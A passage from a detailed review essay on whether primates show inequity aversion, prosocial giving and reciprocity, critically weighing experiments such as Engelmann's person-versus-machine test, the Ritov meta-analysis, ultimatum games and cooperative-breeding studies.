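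Brosnan and de Waal replied that Roma's team had not shown that its monkeys strongly preferred grapes. Without a strong preference, neither frustration nor inequity would have much effect. They also re-analysed part of their own data and found no sign that earlier grapes had raised refusals. A larger study by van Wolkenten and colleagues, with 13 capuchins, likewise found that refusals did not depend on the monkey's previous reward. Those monkeys performed worst when they had to work hard and saw a partner get something better. Frustration over earlier grapes is therefore a weak explanation of the capuchin results, but the expectation raised by visible food is harder to dismiss.

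Both explanations leave out the person holding the food. In the food control, a capuchin watches an experimenter pick up a grape, put it where no one will eat it, and then offer cucumber. Another possible explanation is *social disappointment*, which is frustration with a person who could have given something better and did not. It doesn't require a partner, but it does require the animal to treat the person as more than a source of food.

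### Replacing the experimenter with a machine

In *Social disappointment explains chimpanzees' behaviour in the inequity aversion task*, Engelmann, Clift and colleagues (2017) separated these possibilities by varying both whether a person or a machine gave out the food and whether a partner was present. Each explanation implies a different pattern of refusal.

| Explanation | Person instead of machine | Partner instead of empty room |
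|---|---|---|
| Disappointment about food | No difference | No difference |
| Social disappointment | More refusals | No difference |
| Inequity aversion | No difference | More refusals |

Nine chimpanzees took part. On each trial, the chimpanzee pulled a tool out of an apparatus holding one good and one poor piece of food. The good piece then went into a trap and the poor piece onto a table, where the chimpanzee could reach it by putting the tool back. Next door, the good piece went onto the table, whether or not a partner was there to eat it. In one version a person visibly moved the food, and in the other it seemed to drop into place by itself while an experimenter outside the room pulled ropes. Each chimpanzee took part in only one version, but worked both with and without a partner, for four sessions of 24 trials.

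The chimpanzees refused in 26.1 per cent of trials with the person and 2.4 per cent with the machine. Having a partner that got better food did not increase refusals. When a person gave out the food, the chimpanzees refused most when they were alone. Engelmann and colleagues suggest that a companion's eating triggers competition for food, which makes it harder for a chimpanzee to refuse.

The chimpanzees might have refused to make the person treat them better. Engelmann and colleagues doubt this, because the animals almost never begged, threw the tool out of the room in only 1.6 per cent of trials, and showed anger or excitement in about 5 per cent. Mostly they dropped the tool or took it to a corner. The chimpanzees' use of a second apparatus fits the disappointment theory less well. It offered the same poor food, so a chimpanzee disappointed in the person could have turned to it and still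 got the same food, yet the chimpanzees used it about equally often with the person and the machine.

Titchener and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 12 long-tailed macaques, which pulled a lever instead of using a tool. Seven were tested with a person and five with a machine. The monkeys refused in more than 20 per cent of trials with the person and almost never with the machine, according to the Bernstein Network's *Insights into the evolution of the sense of fairness* (2023). Titchener and colleagues think social disappointment acted together with either competition or social facilitation, the tendency to eat more when others are eating. Either of these last two would make a monkey more willing to accept poor food beside a partner.

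These two experiments are strong evidence that something about the person matters, but it is less clear what. When the machine gave out the food, the chimpanzee or macaque had no person in the room, so the experimenters had removed both the person's presence and the person's choice of food. An animal might eat less readily when a human is watching, whatever the human does. A useful control would be to have a person sit by while the machine gives out the food.

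### Combining the data

Most of these experiments used between four and 24 animals of a species, too few to show whether a weak effect is real. Ritov, Völter and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, asked the original researchers for their raw trial-by-trial data. They analysed 23 studies covering 18 species, 302 animals and 60,430 observations. Every study used one subject and one partner, and the subject had to do some work and could then accept or refuse.

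The individual studies disagree. Ritov and colleagues counted six that had reported inequity aversion, five that had reported it only in one sex or under certain conditions, and 12 that had not found it. Some of the partial findings contradict each other. One chimpanzee study found the effect only in males and another only in females, a pattern that could easily come from chance.

Ritov and colleagues then fitted three statistical models to the pooled trials. Each model estimates how a condition changes the *odds* of refusal, which are the probability of refusing divided by the probability of accepting. A coefficient b multiplies the odds by eᵇ, so a coefficient of 0 means no change. The models let each species, study and animal have its own usual refusal rate and its own response to the condition. This prevents strong reactions in a few animals from being mistaken for a general effect.

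| Comparison | Coefficient (95% interval) | p | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner treated better, against all other trials | 0.257 (−0.029 to 0.543) | 0.09 | 1.29 |
| Better food shown or eaten, against trials with neither | 0.513 (0.108 to 0.955) | 0.03 | 1.67 |
| Partner treated better, against better food merely shown | −0.001 (−0.392 to 0.347) | 0.99 | 1.00 |

For an animal that refuses 10 per cent of ordinary offers, these figures mean refusing about 13 per cent when a partner does better and about 16 per cent when better food is on show. The two comparisons overlap, because when a partner gets a grape, a grape is also on show. The third model therefore matters most. It uses only trials in which better food was on show, or the partner did less work for the same food. In those trials, the best estimate is that the partner's advantage has no additional effect on refusals.

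These results do not prove that no animal minds unequal rewards. If an animal refuses 16 per cent of offers when better food is only shown, the third interval is compatible with a refusal rate of anywhere from 11 to 21 per cent when a partner gets the food. The debate began with capuchins, and they remain the least settled case. The third model could include only three studies with 30 capuchins, and their coefficient was 0.332, with an interval from −0.156 to 0.830. Capuchins could therefore have a fairly strong aversion to inequity or none. For chimpanzees the estimate was slightly below zero, also with a wide interval.

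Pooling could also hide a real effect in a few species. Ritov and colleagues checked this by analysing only species in which earlier work had reported inequity aversion. That choice favours the hypothesis, but the effect was still not statistically significant (coefficient 0.200, p = 0.25). In similar experiments on people, comparison does have an effect beyond disappointment, so the method can detect inequity aversion where it is strong.

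Other limits are harder to overcome. Ritov and colleagues planned only the first model in advance. They could not obtain data from seven eligible studies, although only one of those had reported inequity aversion. They had no record of what each animal had eaten before, so they could not test for frustration over earlier rewards. Only two of the studies they included used a machine, too few to distinguish disappointment about food from disappointment with a person.

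The analysis also excludes most research on dogs, which has often reported inequity aversion. Those studies count how many commands a dog obeys before it gives up, and that measure does not fit a model of acceptance and refusal. It also excludes experiments in which the animal chooses between two divisions of food. Fletcher ran one with seven male capuchins. A monkey could open either of two drawers, each holding one piece of food for itself. One drawer also delivered one piece to a partner, and the other delivered three. The monkeys chose the equal drawer more often than chance when a partner was present, and chose at random when alone.

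Disappointment does not easily explain Fletcher's result, since the monkey got the same food either way and could see the three extra pieces in both conditions. The result would be the best evidence for inequity aversion in capuchins if the effect were more robust, but only one of the seven monkeys showed a significant preference individually. A monkey might also avoid feeding a rival for competitive reasons, without comparing shares. Ulber, Hamann and Tomasello (2017) found no aversion to unequal divisions in nine chimpanzees, which simply tried to get as much as they could.

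Ritov and colleagues also left out joint tasks, although fairness should matter most when animals divide the rewards of joint work. In *Exploring the Cognitive Capacities of Japanese Macaques in a Cooperation Game*, macaques that had worked together were more likely to show stress or aggression after getting the smaller reward than after an equal division. The experimenters could not rule out that the monkeys reacted this way only because they expected the larger reward they could see.

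### Bonobos and a machine

The best recent evidence for inequity aversion comes from bonobos. In *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions*, Radovanović, Lorskens and colleagues (2025) tested six bonobos at Leipzig Zoo, first with tokens and then with a version of Engelmann's apparatus.

In the token task, buckets of both foods stood in view throughout. The bonobos traded less readily when their partner got grapes. To gain statistical power, Radovanović and colleagues added data from an earlier study of bonobos by Bräuer's group, which brought the total to nine animals. The odds of a successful trade were 3.25 times as high when rewards were equal as when they were unequal. The bonobos refused outright in only 57 of the 1,138 new trials.

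The pooled analysis of the token task is weaker evidence than its small p-value suggests. The model allowed bonobos to differ in how often they refused overall, but not in how strongly unequal rewards affected them, so one or two sensitive animals could account for much of the effect. Disappointment could also explain the result. The grapes were always visible, but the experimenter picked one up and handed it over only in the unequal condition. Radovanović and colleagues acknowledge that moving the food might have raised the subject's hopes.

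Their second experiment dealt with this by using the machine. Surprisingly, the bonobos refused most when the machine gave better food to a partner who was present, and less when it sent the better food to an empty room. Neither the sight of the food nor disappointment with a person can explain this difference. Chimpanzees in almost the same set-up had hardly ever refused the machine.

But inequity aversion does not explain the whole pattern either. When a person gave the better food to a partner, the bonobos did not refuse more often than when they were alone. An animal that objects to getting less should object in both cases, and in the token task the same bonobos had apparently objected when a person rewarded them unequally. Radovanović and colleagues say they have no plausible explanation, but speculate that bonobos may be more docile than chimpanzees towards people who feed them.

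The sample was also very small, with only three bonobos using the machine. All three worked with a partner first, because the experimenters had to repeat the condition without a partner after the apparatus failed to drop the food next door. The faulty sessions gave similar results, which is somewhat reassuring, but a repeat with a dozen bonobos and a balanced order of conditions could easily give different results.

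### Friends, strangers and groups

If animals compare themselves with a partner, it should matter who the partner is. In the token task, bonobos refused unequal rewards less often when the partner was one they groomed a lot, much as people in close relationships often care less about who owes whom. But the model behind this result was unstable, recovering the effect in only 28 per cent of simulations, and the effect did not appear when Radovanović and colleagues measured friendship by how often two bonobos sat together.

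In other species, closer relationships have been linked to both weaker and stronger reactions to unequal rewards. Chimpanzees that had lived together for longer were less likely to refuse in one early study. Male marmosets objected to unequal rewards only when the partner was their mate, and dogs that slept touching each other needed more commands to keep working when the partner was better rewarded. Inequity aversion could explain either pattern, since animals may tolerate a close partner's advantage more easily or may be more likely to compare themselves with that partner, so neither pattern does much to support it.

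Pairs in adjoining cages are an odd setting for social animals. Brosnan and her colleagues have since run the experiment in groups, first with squirrel monkeys and then with capuchins and chimpanzees. A 2026 paper by Martínez and colleagues, listed in Brosnan's *Articles*, reports that chimpanzees' responses to getting less in a group depended on the quality of the food and on their relationships with the group members present. A test that always pairs a chimpanzee with one chosen partner would miss much of this variation.

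Simmons and colleagues, in a paper in press on the same list, report that non-human primates did not react negatively when the inequality in outcomes was inconsistent. Primates may object to inequality only when it is consistent. The result would also follow from the prediction-error rule, since an animal that sees better food only occasionally has less reason to expect it.

### Does inequity aversion go with cooperation?

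Brosnan and de Waal's *cooperation hypothesis* is an evolutionary explanation for why some species would object to unequal rewards and others would not. Animals that work with partners outside their family risk being exploited. An animal that notices it is getting less than its partner can protest or look for a better partner, and so do better in the long run. An animal that works only with its mate and relatives gains less from comparing rewards, because it shares their interests. The reaction should therefore be strongest in species that regularly cooperate with non-relatives.

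Some of the evidence fits. Capuchins, chimpanzees and rhesus macaques have objected to unequal rewards in at least one experiment each. Five orangutans, which live largely alone, did not object, and neither did owl monkeys, which live in pairs. The bonobo results would fit too, since bonobos groom, share food and form alliances well beyond their families.

The main problem with the hypothesis is that it grew out of the same experiments that people now cite in its favour. Ritov and colleagues add that it does not specify how much cooperation is enough. Gorillas cooperate with non-relatives, but when eight of them did not object to unequal rewards, the experimenters took this as support, reasoning that gorillas cooperate less than chimpanzees. If the gorillas had objected, that would presumably have counted as support too. When Ritov and colleagues pooled the species that had reportedly shown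 inequity aversion, all of them cooperative, they did not find the effect.

Chimpanzees and bonobos are another difficulty for the cooperation explanation. Both species cooperate extensively, so both should object to unequal rewards. If only bonobos object, cooperation cannot be the whole explanation.

It is also unclear how much these animals cooperate in the wild. When the capuchin study appeared, the primatologist Joan Silk told Science News that monkeys work with unrelated partners in laboratories but show very little sign of doing so in nature. *Do chimpanzees really care about equity*, a commentary on the website of the International Cognition and Culture Institute, similarly asks why capuchins would need a sense of fairness if cooperation plays such a small part in their lives. Ritov and colleagues suggest that animals that do cooperate may settle who gets what by other means, such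 as rank. A low-ranking monkey would soon go hungry if it threw away its food whenever a higher-ranking one ate better.

The experiments are also a poor test of the hypothesis, which concerns how one partner treats another. In the token task, a human decides who gets what, so the partner does nothing wrong. Refusing neither punishes the partner nor lets the monkey find a new one.

### What each explanation would require

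Brosnan told Science News in 2003 that the experiment "implies that the human sense of fairness is evolved" and not solely learned. Even if capuchins do object to inequality, her conclusion does not follow, because they could have learned to object.

Disappointment about food is the explanation that requires the fewest assumptions, because the prediction-error rule already accounts for it without any social mechanism. But the rule doesn't explain why a monkey would refuse the food. Even if cucumber is worth only 0.3 to a monkey that expected 1, it is still worth more than nothing, so a monkey that only weighed rewards would eat it. Refusal requires something else, perhaps frustration strong enough to suppress appetite. Tinklepaugh's monkeys left their lettuce when no partner was in sight getting better food, so this additional factor need not have evolved for dealing with companions.

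Social disappointment looks more like a specialised response, because the animal reacts to a person but not to a machine that delivers the same food. Engelmann and colleagues connect it with the way chimpanzees keep track of how individual partners treat them, and it might come from circuitry dedicated to managing such relationships. But captive chimpanzees and macaques have also spent their lives with people who hold back good food and sometimes relent. They have no such history with machines, so general learning would also lead them to expect different things from the two. Researchers could test this by reversing the experience, using a machine that improves its offer after a refusal and a person who never does. If the difference is learned, the animals should come to refuse the machine's food and accept the person's.

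True inequity aversion would be the best candidate for something built in. The envy term in Fehr and Schmidt's formula could be a built-in punishment that an animal feels whenever a companion has something better. This would be a much simpler mechanism than the one Ritov and colleagues consider, in which the animal tracks how the experimenter treats each animal, realises that equal treatment was possible, and concludes that it has been wronged. A species that can't reason this way might still dislike seeing a companion do better.

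Such a dislike could also be learned. Where food is limited, a companion's grape often means one grape fewer for oneself, so the sight of it comes to predict a loss. In the laboratory the partner's grape doesn't reduce the subject's share, so a learned dislike should fade over many trials, as the learned value of another's hug did in the earlier example, while a built-in dislike should persist. In the 2003 experiment refusals rose when a partner was present, which seems to favour a built-in dislike. But 25 trials are very few compared with a lifetime of competing for food, and seeing the partner eat may have kept renewing the subject's hope of a grape. Running the machine condition for several hundred trials, with and without a partner, would be a better test, and bonobos would be the obvious species to start with.

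## Experiments in which an animal can give food or divide it

A capuchin that throws away its cucumber doesn't affect the monkey beside it. To test whether animals care how others fare, researchers have built tasks in which one animal decides what another gets to eat.

### Feeding a partner at no cost

In the *prosocial choice test*, an animal chooses between two options that give it the same food. One option (1/1) also feeds a partner, while the other (1/0) does not. The animal also makes this choice with no partner present. If it wants its partner to eat, it should choose 1/1 more often when the partner is there.

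Testing chimpanzees without a partner is essential, because they tend to choose the side with more food even when they can't have the extra. *Task Design Influences Prosociality in Captive Chimpanzees* reports a very slight preference for options that fed a partner. That preference disappeared when both options put out the same amount of food and the partner could get its share from only one.

The best-known negative result is in *Chimpanzees are indifferent to the welfare of unrelated group members* (Silk, Brosnan and colleagues, 2005). The study tested seven chimpanzees in Louisiana and 11 in Texas, with familiar companions as partners. The Louisiana chimpanzees chose 1/1 (food for both sides) in 56 per cent of trials when alone and 58 per cent with a partner. The Texas chimpanzees chose it in 48 per cent of trials in both conditions. None of the 18 chose 1/1 significantly more often with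 a partner, and the position of the food affected their choices more than the partner did.

This result is good evidence against a strong preference shared by all the chimpanzees, but weaker evidence about individuals. Silk and colleagues calculate that if all seven Louisiana chimpanzees had been 15 per cent more likely to choose 1/1 with a partner, there was only a 3.5 per cent chance of missing the effect in all seven. That implies roughly a 62 per cent chance of missing it in any one animal, so one or two generous chimpanzees could easily have gone unnoticed.

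*Chimpanzees are spontaneously generous after all* (2011) reports that Victoria Horner, de Waal and their colleagues suspected earlier designs had been too complicated. They let seven adult females pick tokens from a bucket and trade them for fruit wrapped in paper. One kind of token earned fruit for both chimpanzees, and the other earned it only for the chooser. According to National Geographic's *Charity of the apes*, the females picked the sharing token about 59 per cent of the time with a partner and 46 per cent without one, so a partner multiplied the odds of a generous choice by about 1.7. The 95 per cent intervals for this effect in the 2005 experiment reach 1.6 for Louisiana and 1.4 for Texas. Both are below 1.7, so the two results conflict, but by less than the words "indifferent" and "generous" suggest.

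Horner's result also has weak points. The psychologist Michael Tomasello told The New York Times (2011) that Horner's team had left the sessions without a partner until last, when the chimpanzees might have tired of the sharing token. Tennie and colleagues add that the chimpanzees might have learned to like the sound of someone unwrapping fruit, and that Horner's team did not check whether the animals understood the task.

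Later tests have given mixed results. In *Adult bonobos show no prosociality*, bonobos chose 1/1 in 53 per cent of trials when a partner could get the food and 49 per cent when none could. Capuchins showed no preference for feeding a partner in the touch-screen test in *Insights into Intraspecies Variation in Primate Prosocial Behavior*. But in *Touch-screen-guided task reveals a prosocial choice tendency by chimpanzees*, six chimpanzees, tested as mothers with their offspring, could feed themselves, the other, or both, and fed both in 79 per cent of choices. Kinship may explain the difference, or the chimpanzees may have been drawn to feeding both because that option put out the most food.

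### What a failure can mean

An animal that chooses at random may not care about its partner, or it may not understand that its choice feeds the partner. It may also care but be too absorbed in its own food to act on that concern.

Silk and colleagues tested whether their chimpanzees understood the choices. In Texas they mixed in trials in which one option fed only the chooser and the other fed only the partner, and the chimpanzees fed themselves in over 90 per cent of the trials in which they responded. Partners sometimes begged, as if they knew who controlled the food. But a chimpanzee can know which handle brings its own food without understanding that the handle also affects what its partner gets.

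Failing this kind of test may reveal little about a species. Young children can fail a similar one, and few people would conclude from this that toddlers are indifferent to everyone around them. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* describes a version in which 18-month-olds chose at random, and two-year-olds chose the generous option only if the other person said she wanted the food.

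Tomasello favours the idea that food makes chimpanzees less willing to help. He told The New York Times that they help others when they lose nothing by it but don't give up food. In the touch-screen experiment, chimpanzees that could feed only themselves or only their relative usually fed themselves. Yet competition over food can't easily explain the result in Louisiana and Texas, where the chooser ate the same amount either way. Tennie and colleagues also cite an experiment in which chimpanzees could release either food or a non-food object to a partner, and helped equally often with both.

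### Does releasing a peg count as helping?

Chimpanzees look more generous when another individual visibly needs something. They hand people objects the people can't reach, and they have unchained doors for companions trying to get through. Tennie and colleagues suspect that training explains some of this. Caregivers had occasionally rewarded the chimpanzees for handing things back, and habits that are rewarded only occasionally are slow to fade.

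In their own experiment, mentioned earlier, six chimpanzees could release a peg to unlock a partner's food box, while seven others could release a peg to lock it. Between tests with a partner, each chimpanzee could walk round to the box and collect the food itself, which showed whether it knew what the peg did.

| Stage | Release unlocks box | Release locks box |
|---|---|---|
| First trials with a partner | 83% | 86% |
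| Alone, before training | 25% | 61% |
| Alone, after training | 96% | 0% |
| With a partner, after training | Under 10% | About 15% |

*Share of trials in which the chimpanzees released the peg.*

In the first tests, the chimpanzees seem to have played with the peg regardless of what it did, and they lost interest within a few trials. The strongest evidence against the idea that they wanted to help is that, after training, the six chimpanzees in the first group released the peg almost every time they could collect the food, but hardly ever when only their partner could.

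Melis, Engelmann and Warneken (2018), in *Chimpanzee helping is real, not a byproduct*, reply that the second group could have learned to ignore the peg without understanding that it locked the box. This criticism is fair, but it doesn't apply to the first group, whose results are limited instead by the very small sample of six animals. They also argue that the chimpanzees may not have noticed that their partner needed help. Pooling six earlier experiments, they found that chimpanzees helped more when the recipient reached for an object, struggled with a door or otherwise signalled a need. The difference was fairly large, at 0.73 standard deviations.

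Jensen, Tennie and Call (2018), in *Reply to 'Chimpanzee helping is real, not a byproduct'*, answer that recipients in their experiment did signal, such as by stamping or clapping, and that this made the first group less likely to release the peg. Their figures don't support the second claim, because those chimpanzees released the peg in 9 per cent of trials with a signal and 6 per cent without one. The statistical test appears to compare trials that had a signal but no release with trials that had a release but no signal. It would therefore show only that signals were more common than releases. There were too few releases to determine whether signals matter.

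Their re-analysis of an earlier experiment by Melis is more useful. Chimpanzees were drawn to the peg when the recipient was active, but once there, they released it about equally often whether the recipient was active or passive. This fits the idea that chimpanzees go where something is happening and then fiddle with what they find. That idea can't explain another finding that Melis and colleagues cite, in which chimpanzees gave a companion whichever of two tools it needed, although it had reached vaguely towards both. Those chimpanzees understood what the companion wanted, but they may have wanted it to succeed or may have learned that handing something over stops begging.

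### The ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, unlike the cucumber task, a refusal leaves both players with nothing, so Fehr and Schmidt's formula can favour refusing. Suppose the proposer keeps five pieces of food and offers one:

accept: 1 − α × (5 − 1) = 1 − 4α

refuse: 0

A responder whose envy, α, exceeds 0.25 should refuse. Sánchez-Amaro and Rossano (2021) note in *Chimpanzees and bonobos use social leverage in an ultimatum game* that people usually offer around 40 per cent and refuse offers below 20 per cent, although this varies between cultures.

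In a 2007 game run by Keith Jensen's team, chimpanzee proposers mostly chose the split that gave them the most, and responders accepted almost anything, including offers of nothing. A 2012 version by Kaiser and colleagues found much the same in chimpanzees and bonobos, but did not report the same readiness to accept offers of nothing. In 2013, Proctor and colleagues had chimpanzees propose splits using tokens, which the responder then traded for food for both animals. These proposers made fair offers, but their responders also accepted every offer.

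It is doubtful whether the responders understood that they could refuse. In most of these games, refusing meant sitting still, sometimes for up to a minute, and apes find it hard to respond by doing nothing. Responders even accepted some offers of nothing, although an ape that cared only about food had no reason to accept them and an even slightly envious one had a reason to refuse. These responders may have been working the apparatus just to get to the next trial. If so, their acceptance of unfair offers is poor evidence that they don't mind unfairness. The fair offers in the token version are also hard to interpret, because those proposers never met a refusal that might have taught them to offer more.

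Sánchez-Amaro and Rossano gave six chimpanzees and three bonobos an active way to refuse. In half the sessions, the responder could open a separate compartment and take the food inside, which left the proposer with nothing.

| Proposer's choice (proposer–responder) | Food in the compartment | Offer a selfish responder refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 5–1 or 3–3 | 2 | 5–1 |
| 1–5 or 3–3 | 4 | 3–3 |

The second row distinguishes selfishness from fairness, because a selfish responder should refuse an equal split. Overall, responders refused more often when the compartment held more than the offer. Proposers also offered more when the responder had this alternative. So apes can refuse, at least when refusing gets them more food. No one has yet shown an ape giving up food to punish a stingy offer, as people do.

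The proposers' generosity could be a learned response to refusals. Sánchez-Amaro and Rossano prefer this explanation because it doesn't require apes to foresee what a partner will do. But gradual learning would suggest that offers change over the test sessions, and they did not change measurably. Proposers were also slightly more generous to a partner without an alternative than when they played alone. Of the results from this game, that one comes closest to showing concern for the partner.

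### Better food for oneself, or food for the group

In Hopper, Lambeth and colleagues (2013), *When given the opportunity, chimpanzees maximize personal gain*, chimpanzees could get themselves a better reward. All 16 had learned that passing a token through a small picture frame on the cage earned a grape, whatever the usual reward was. When they were getting celery, they used the frame about equally often whether their partner was getting celery or grapes. They used it much less when they were already getting grapes.

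Envy should have made the frame more attractive when the partner had grapes, and a dislike of having better food than the partner should have made it less attractive when both had celery. Neither effect appeared. Hopper and colleagues point out that the chimpanzees could change only their own food, so the experiment can't show whether they cared about their partner's. The partner also had a frame, so a chimpanzee could trade for better food without necessarily ending up with better food than its partner.

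The Max Planck Society's *Chimpanzees are better at solving resource dilemmas in larger, more tolerant groups* (2026) describes an experiment with a sharper conflict between eating and sharing. Chimpanzees dipped sticks into a pool of yoghurt, but the same sticks held up its lid. If the chimpanzees removed every stick, the lid closed permanently. To keep the yoghurt available, at least one chimpanzee had to leave its stick in place and go without for a while. The researchers compared this with a pool that had no lid.

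Pairs usually pulled out both sticks quickly, whether or not there was a lid. Groups of four left one stick in for 83 seconds longer on average when there was a lid. Tolerant groups, whose members often sat close together and seldom fought, did best. The yoghurt also lasted longer when the highest-ranking chimpanzee was the one without a stick to lick.

The groups of four clearly responded to the lid, but they may not have held back for the others' benefit. A chimpanzee that waits also keeps the yoghurt available for itself. Waiting is also less of a burden in a group of four, where one in four has to hold back instead of one in two. A low-ranking chimpanzee might leave a stick alone because it fears the one beside it. Still, chimpanzees that failed in pairs did better in fours, and nearly all the choice tests and ultimatum games used pairs.

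### Species that share the care of infants

Burkart, Allon and colleagues (2014), in *The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation*, tested whole groups. They placed food on a sliding board outside the cage, with a handle too far from the food for one animal to pull and eat at the same time. If the animal let go of the handle, the board slid away. An animal could eat only if another group member left the spot nearest the food, pulled the handle and held it.

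They ran this test on 24 groups from 15 species, including three groups of kindergarten children, and scored each group by how often its members delivered food. They then compared several possible predictors, such as brain size, tolerance and strong bonds between mates. The best predictor was the share of infant care provided by individuals other than the mother. Marmosets and tamarins, small monkeys in which fathers and older siblings carry and feed the young, scored high, while chimpanzees scored low. In the last regular session, one group of lion tamarins delivered food in 98.6 per cent of trials.

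Shared care was the best explanation by a wide margin on a standard measure of fit that penalises complexity. Among the non-human species, it was 16 points ahead of the next best explanation, strong bonds between mates, and a gap of 10 is normally decisive. But the data for 11 of the 15 species came from a single group each, and groups of the same species can differ considerably. Marmosets and tamarins also belong to one family, so their generosity may have evolved only once. The statistical method allows for shared ancestry, but it doesn't add independent cases.

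Burkart and colleagues conclude that shared infant care favours the evolution of a motive to provide for others unprompted. Their controls make it unlikely that the animals pulled simply out of habit. About one trial in six let an animal pull food within its own reach, which could have kept it pulling at other times. But it had the same opportunity in sessions when the bowl was otherwise empty, and the scores counted only animals that pulled significantly more when there was food for others. In another control, a grid covered the food so that no animal could reach it. An animal that pulled to feed the others should gradually have stopped, and Burkart and colleagues say that even small-brained marmosets and tamarins pass these checks.

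The monkeys' upbringing could have produced the same motive. A young marmoset takes food from its relatives and later helps to feed infants, so it has years to learn that good things happen when others eat. Five sessions of 70 unrewarded trials might do little to undo that learning. These species might also have evolved to watch each other more closely, with each animal learning the rest. Comparing species can't separate these possibilities, because the species that evolved with shared infant care are also the ones whose young grow up with it. Testing marmosets that have never helped with an infant would be more informative.

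The children closely fit the pattern for the other primates, which Burkart and colleagues take as evidence that human generosity also began with shared infant care. They tested the children without a teacher in the room, to reduce the pressure to behave well. But the youngest were over four, and by that age most children have often heard an adult tell them to share.

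## Returning favours: field records and experiments

Most of the giving experiments tested what an animal does for a partner that had not recently helped it. In a stable group, though, most favours are between animals that have helped each other before. A monkey that grooms a companion has probably been groomed by that companion, and may get its help in a fight a month later.

### Three ways to return a favour

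The most obvious mechanism is *calculated reciprocity*, in which an animal remembers what it has given and received, and gives until the two are equal. Schweinfurth and Call (2019), in *Reciprocity*, note that people do this mainly with strangers and business partners.

A simpler mechanism is *attitudinal reciprocity*, in which an animal mirrors its partner's present attitude. It remembers only whether their last encounter went well, and treats the partner accordingly the next time.

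In *emotional bookkeeping*, each favour makes an animal like the giver more, and this liking lasts. The animal gives most to the companions it likes best.

Attitudes and likings need little more than the prediction-error rule. Let L be a monkey's liking for a companion, R the worth of what the companion does in an encounter, and α the learning rate:

new L = L + α × (R − L)

If α is 1, L depends only on the latest encounter, which is attitudinal reciprocity. If α is 0.1, each encounter shifts L only slightly, and L becomes a running average of the companion's past behaviour. Suppose an old friend (L = 1) refuses to groom the monkey, while a newcomer (L = 0) grooms it, a favour worth 1.

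| Learning rate | Liking for the friend afterwards | Liking for the newcomer afterwards | Favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Newcomer |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | Friend |

Either way, the monkey stores one number for each companion. Keeping count of favours takes more memory and implies a different pattern of giving. A monkey that keeps count should give less once it has repaid its debt, whereas repaying a favour doesn't reduce a monkey's liking for its companion.

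Schweinfurth and Call likewise suggest that a helpful partner can become a conditioned stimulus, like the click that comes before a grape.

### What liking has to start from

The rule takes R as given, so grooming must already feel good. *Grooming Up the Hierarchy* describes evidence that being groomed releases opioids in the brain, and that animals ask for more grooming when a drug blocks their opioid receptors. This looks like a built-in reward, but it need not have evolved for exchanging favours. Grooming also keeps fur clean, and a pleasure that evolved for hygiene would train a liking just as well.

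A monkey must also tell its companions apart. Memory is unlikely to be the obstacle, since Schweinfurth and Call cite experiments in which pigeons memorised 800 to 1,200 associations and baboons at least 3,500. But recognising companions might depend on perceptual machinery that evolved for social life. Reciprocity would then combine a dedicated input with general learning, as seemed to happen when the zebrafish learned from a picture of a fish.

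The larger gap is between liking a companion and giving to it. A high L makes the companion worth approaching but doesn't by itself explain helping. The gap is small for grooming, because a monkey that grooms a companion keeps it close and often gets groomed in turn. But for a monkey to send food into a neighbour's cage, something has to make the neighbour's gain attractive, whether that is a built-in reward of the kind Byrnes proposes for friends or a learned expectation of getting something back.

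### Grooming records

The anthropologist Adrian Jaeggi studied how chimpanzees and bonobos exchange grooming and food. According to UC Santa Barbara's *Anthropologist Studies Reciprocity Among Chimpanzees and Bonobos*, he found some evidence of immediate exchange, but much more evidence that favours roughly balanced over long periods. He found no short-term effect in the chimpanzee group, as one would expect if favours depended on how much the animals liked each other and those likings changed slowly.

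Monkeys often groom companions that outrank them, perhaps in return for support in fights. Tests of this idea had given very inconsistent results, but Schino (2007), in *Grooming and agonistic support*, combined 36 studies of 14 species and found that grooming and support were positively related overall. He and Filippo Aureli later analysed grooming among females in 48 groups of 22 species and found that females preferred to groom the companions that groomed them most.

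Such a correlation can arise without reciprocity. Sisters may groom each other because they are sisters, and two monkeys that spend all day together have more opportunities in both directions. The usual remedy is to calculate how much of the correlation remains when the other factor is held constant. If grooming given and grooming received correlate at r, and kinship correlates with each of them at k, the remainder is:

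(r − k²) / (1 − k²)

If r is 0.5 and k is 0.4, the remainder is 0.40, so most of the apparent reciprocity is left after accounting for kinship. If k is instead 0.7, the remainder is 0.02, so kinship explains nearly all of the apparent reciprocity.

Schino and Aureli's result held when they controlled for kinship through the mother, where they had the data, but they did not control for kinship through the father. This omission matters because 80 per cent of the field observations that Benozio, House and Tomasello (2023) reviewed concerned relatives, while 90 per cent of the experiments used non-relatives.

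Time spent together is harder to control for. Holding it constant removes the effect of opportunity, but may also remove part of the effect of liking, because monkeys sit near companions they like. A correlation that survives this control is therefore good evidence of reciprocity, but its disappearance is only weak evidence against it.

Genuine reciprocity can come about in two ways. In *partner control*, a monkey gives a companion more or less depending on what that companion has just done. In *partner choice*, it compares its companions and gives most to the best of them. Schino and Aureli, in *Reciprocity in group-living animals*, conclude that partner choice is the more important of the two in primates. Emotional bookkeeping suits partner choice well, because the monkey only has to compare how much it likes each companion.

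An experiment with a single partner can't detect partner choice. Schweinfurth and Call describe a study of brown capuchins by Sabbatini and colleagues. The monkeys repaid recent favours when they were in pairs, but in groups of three they were more likely to let a close companion take their food than a monkey that had just fed them. The low learning rate produced the same choice in the example above.

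### Repaying a favour in the laboratory

The first experiments on chimpanzees found little evidence that they return favours. In 2008, Melis, Hare and Tomasello found at most weak repayment of recent help, and a year later Brosnan and her colleagues reported that chimpanzees' giving did not come to depend on their partner's. One possible reason was that the animals did not fully understand the apparatus.

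Schmelz, Grüneisen and colleagues (2015), in *Chimpanzees provide benefits to conspecifics after receiving assistance*, therefore tested comprehension first, and only six of their 12 chimpanzees passed. Each of the six then faced a partner across a table that held three food options. The partner could take the first option, which fed only her, or discard it and let the subject choose between the other two. The experimenters had trained the partner always to discard it.

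| Version | Partner gives up | Subject's selfish option | Subject's generous option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 2 pieces | 2 for itself, 0 for partner | 2 for each |
| Costly | 3 pieces | 4 for itself, 0 for partner | 3 for each |

In the version that required no sacrifice, the chimpanzees chose generously in about 75 per cent of trials. They chose at random when the experimenter, rather than the partner, discarded the first option. Early results from the version that required a sacrifice showed far fewer generous choices, though still more after the partner's help than in the control.

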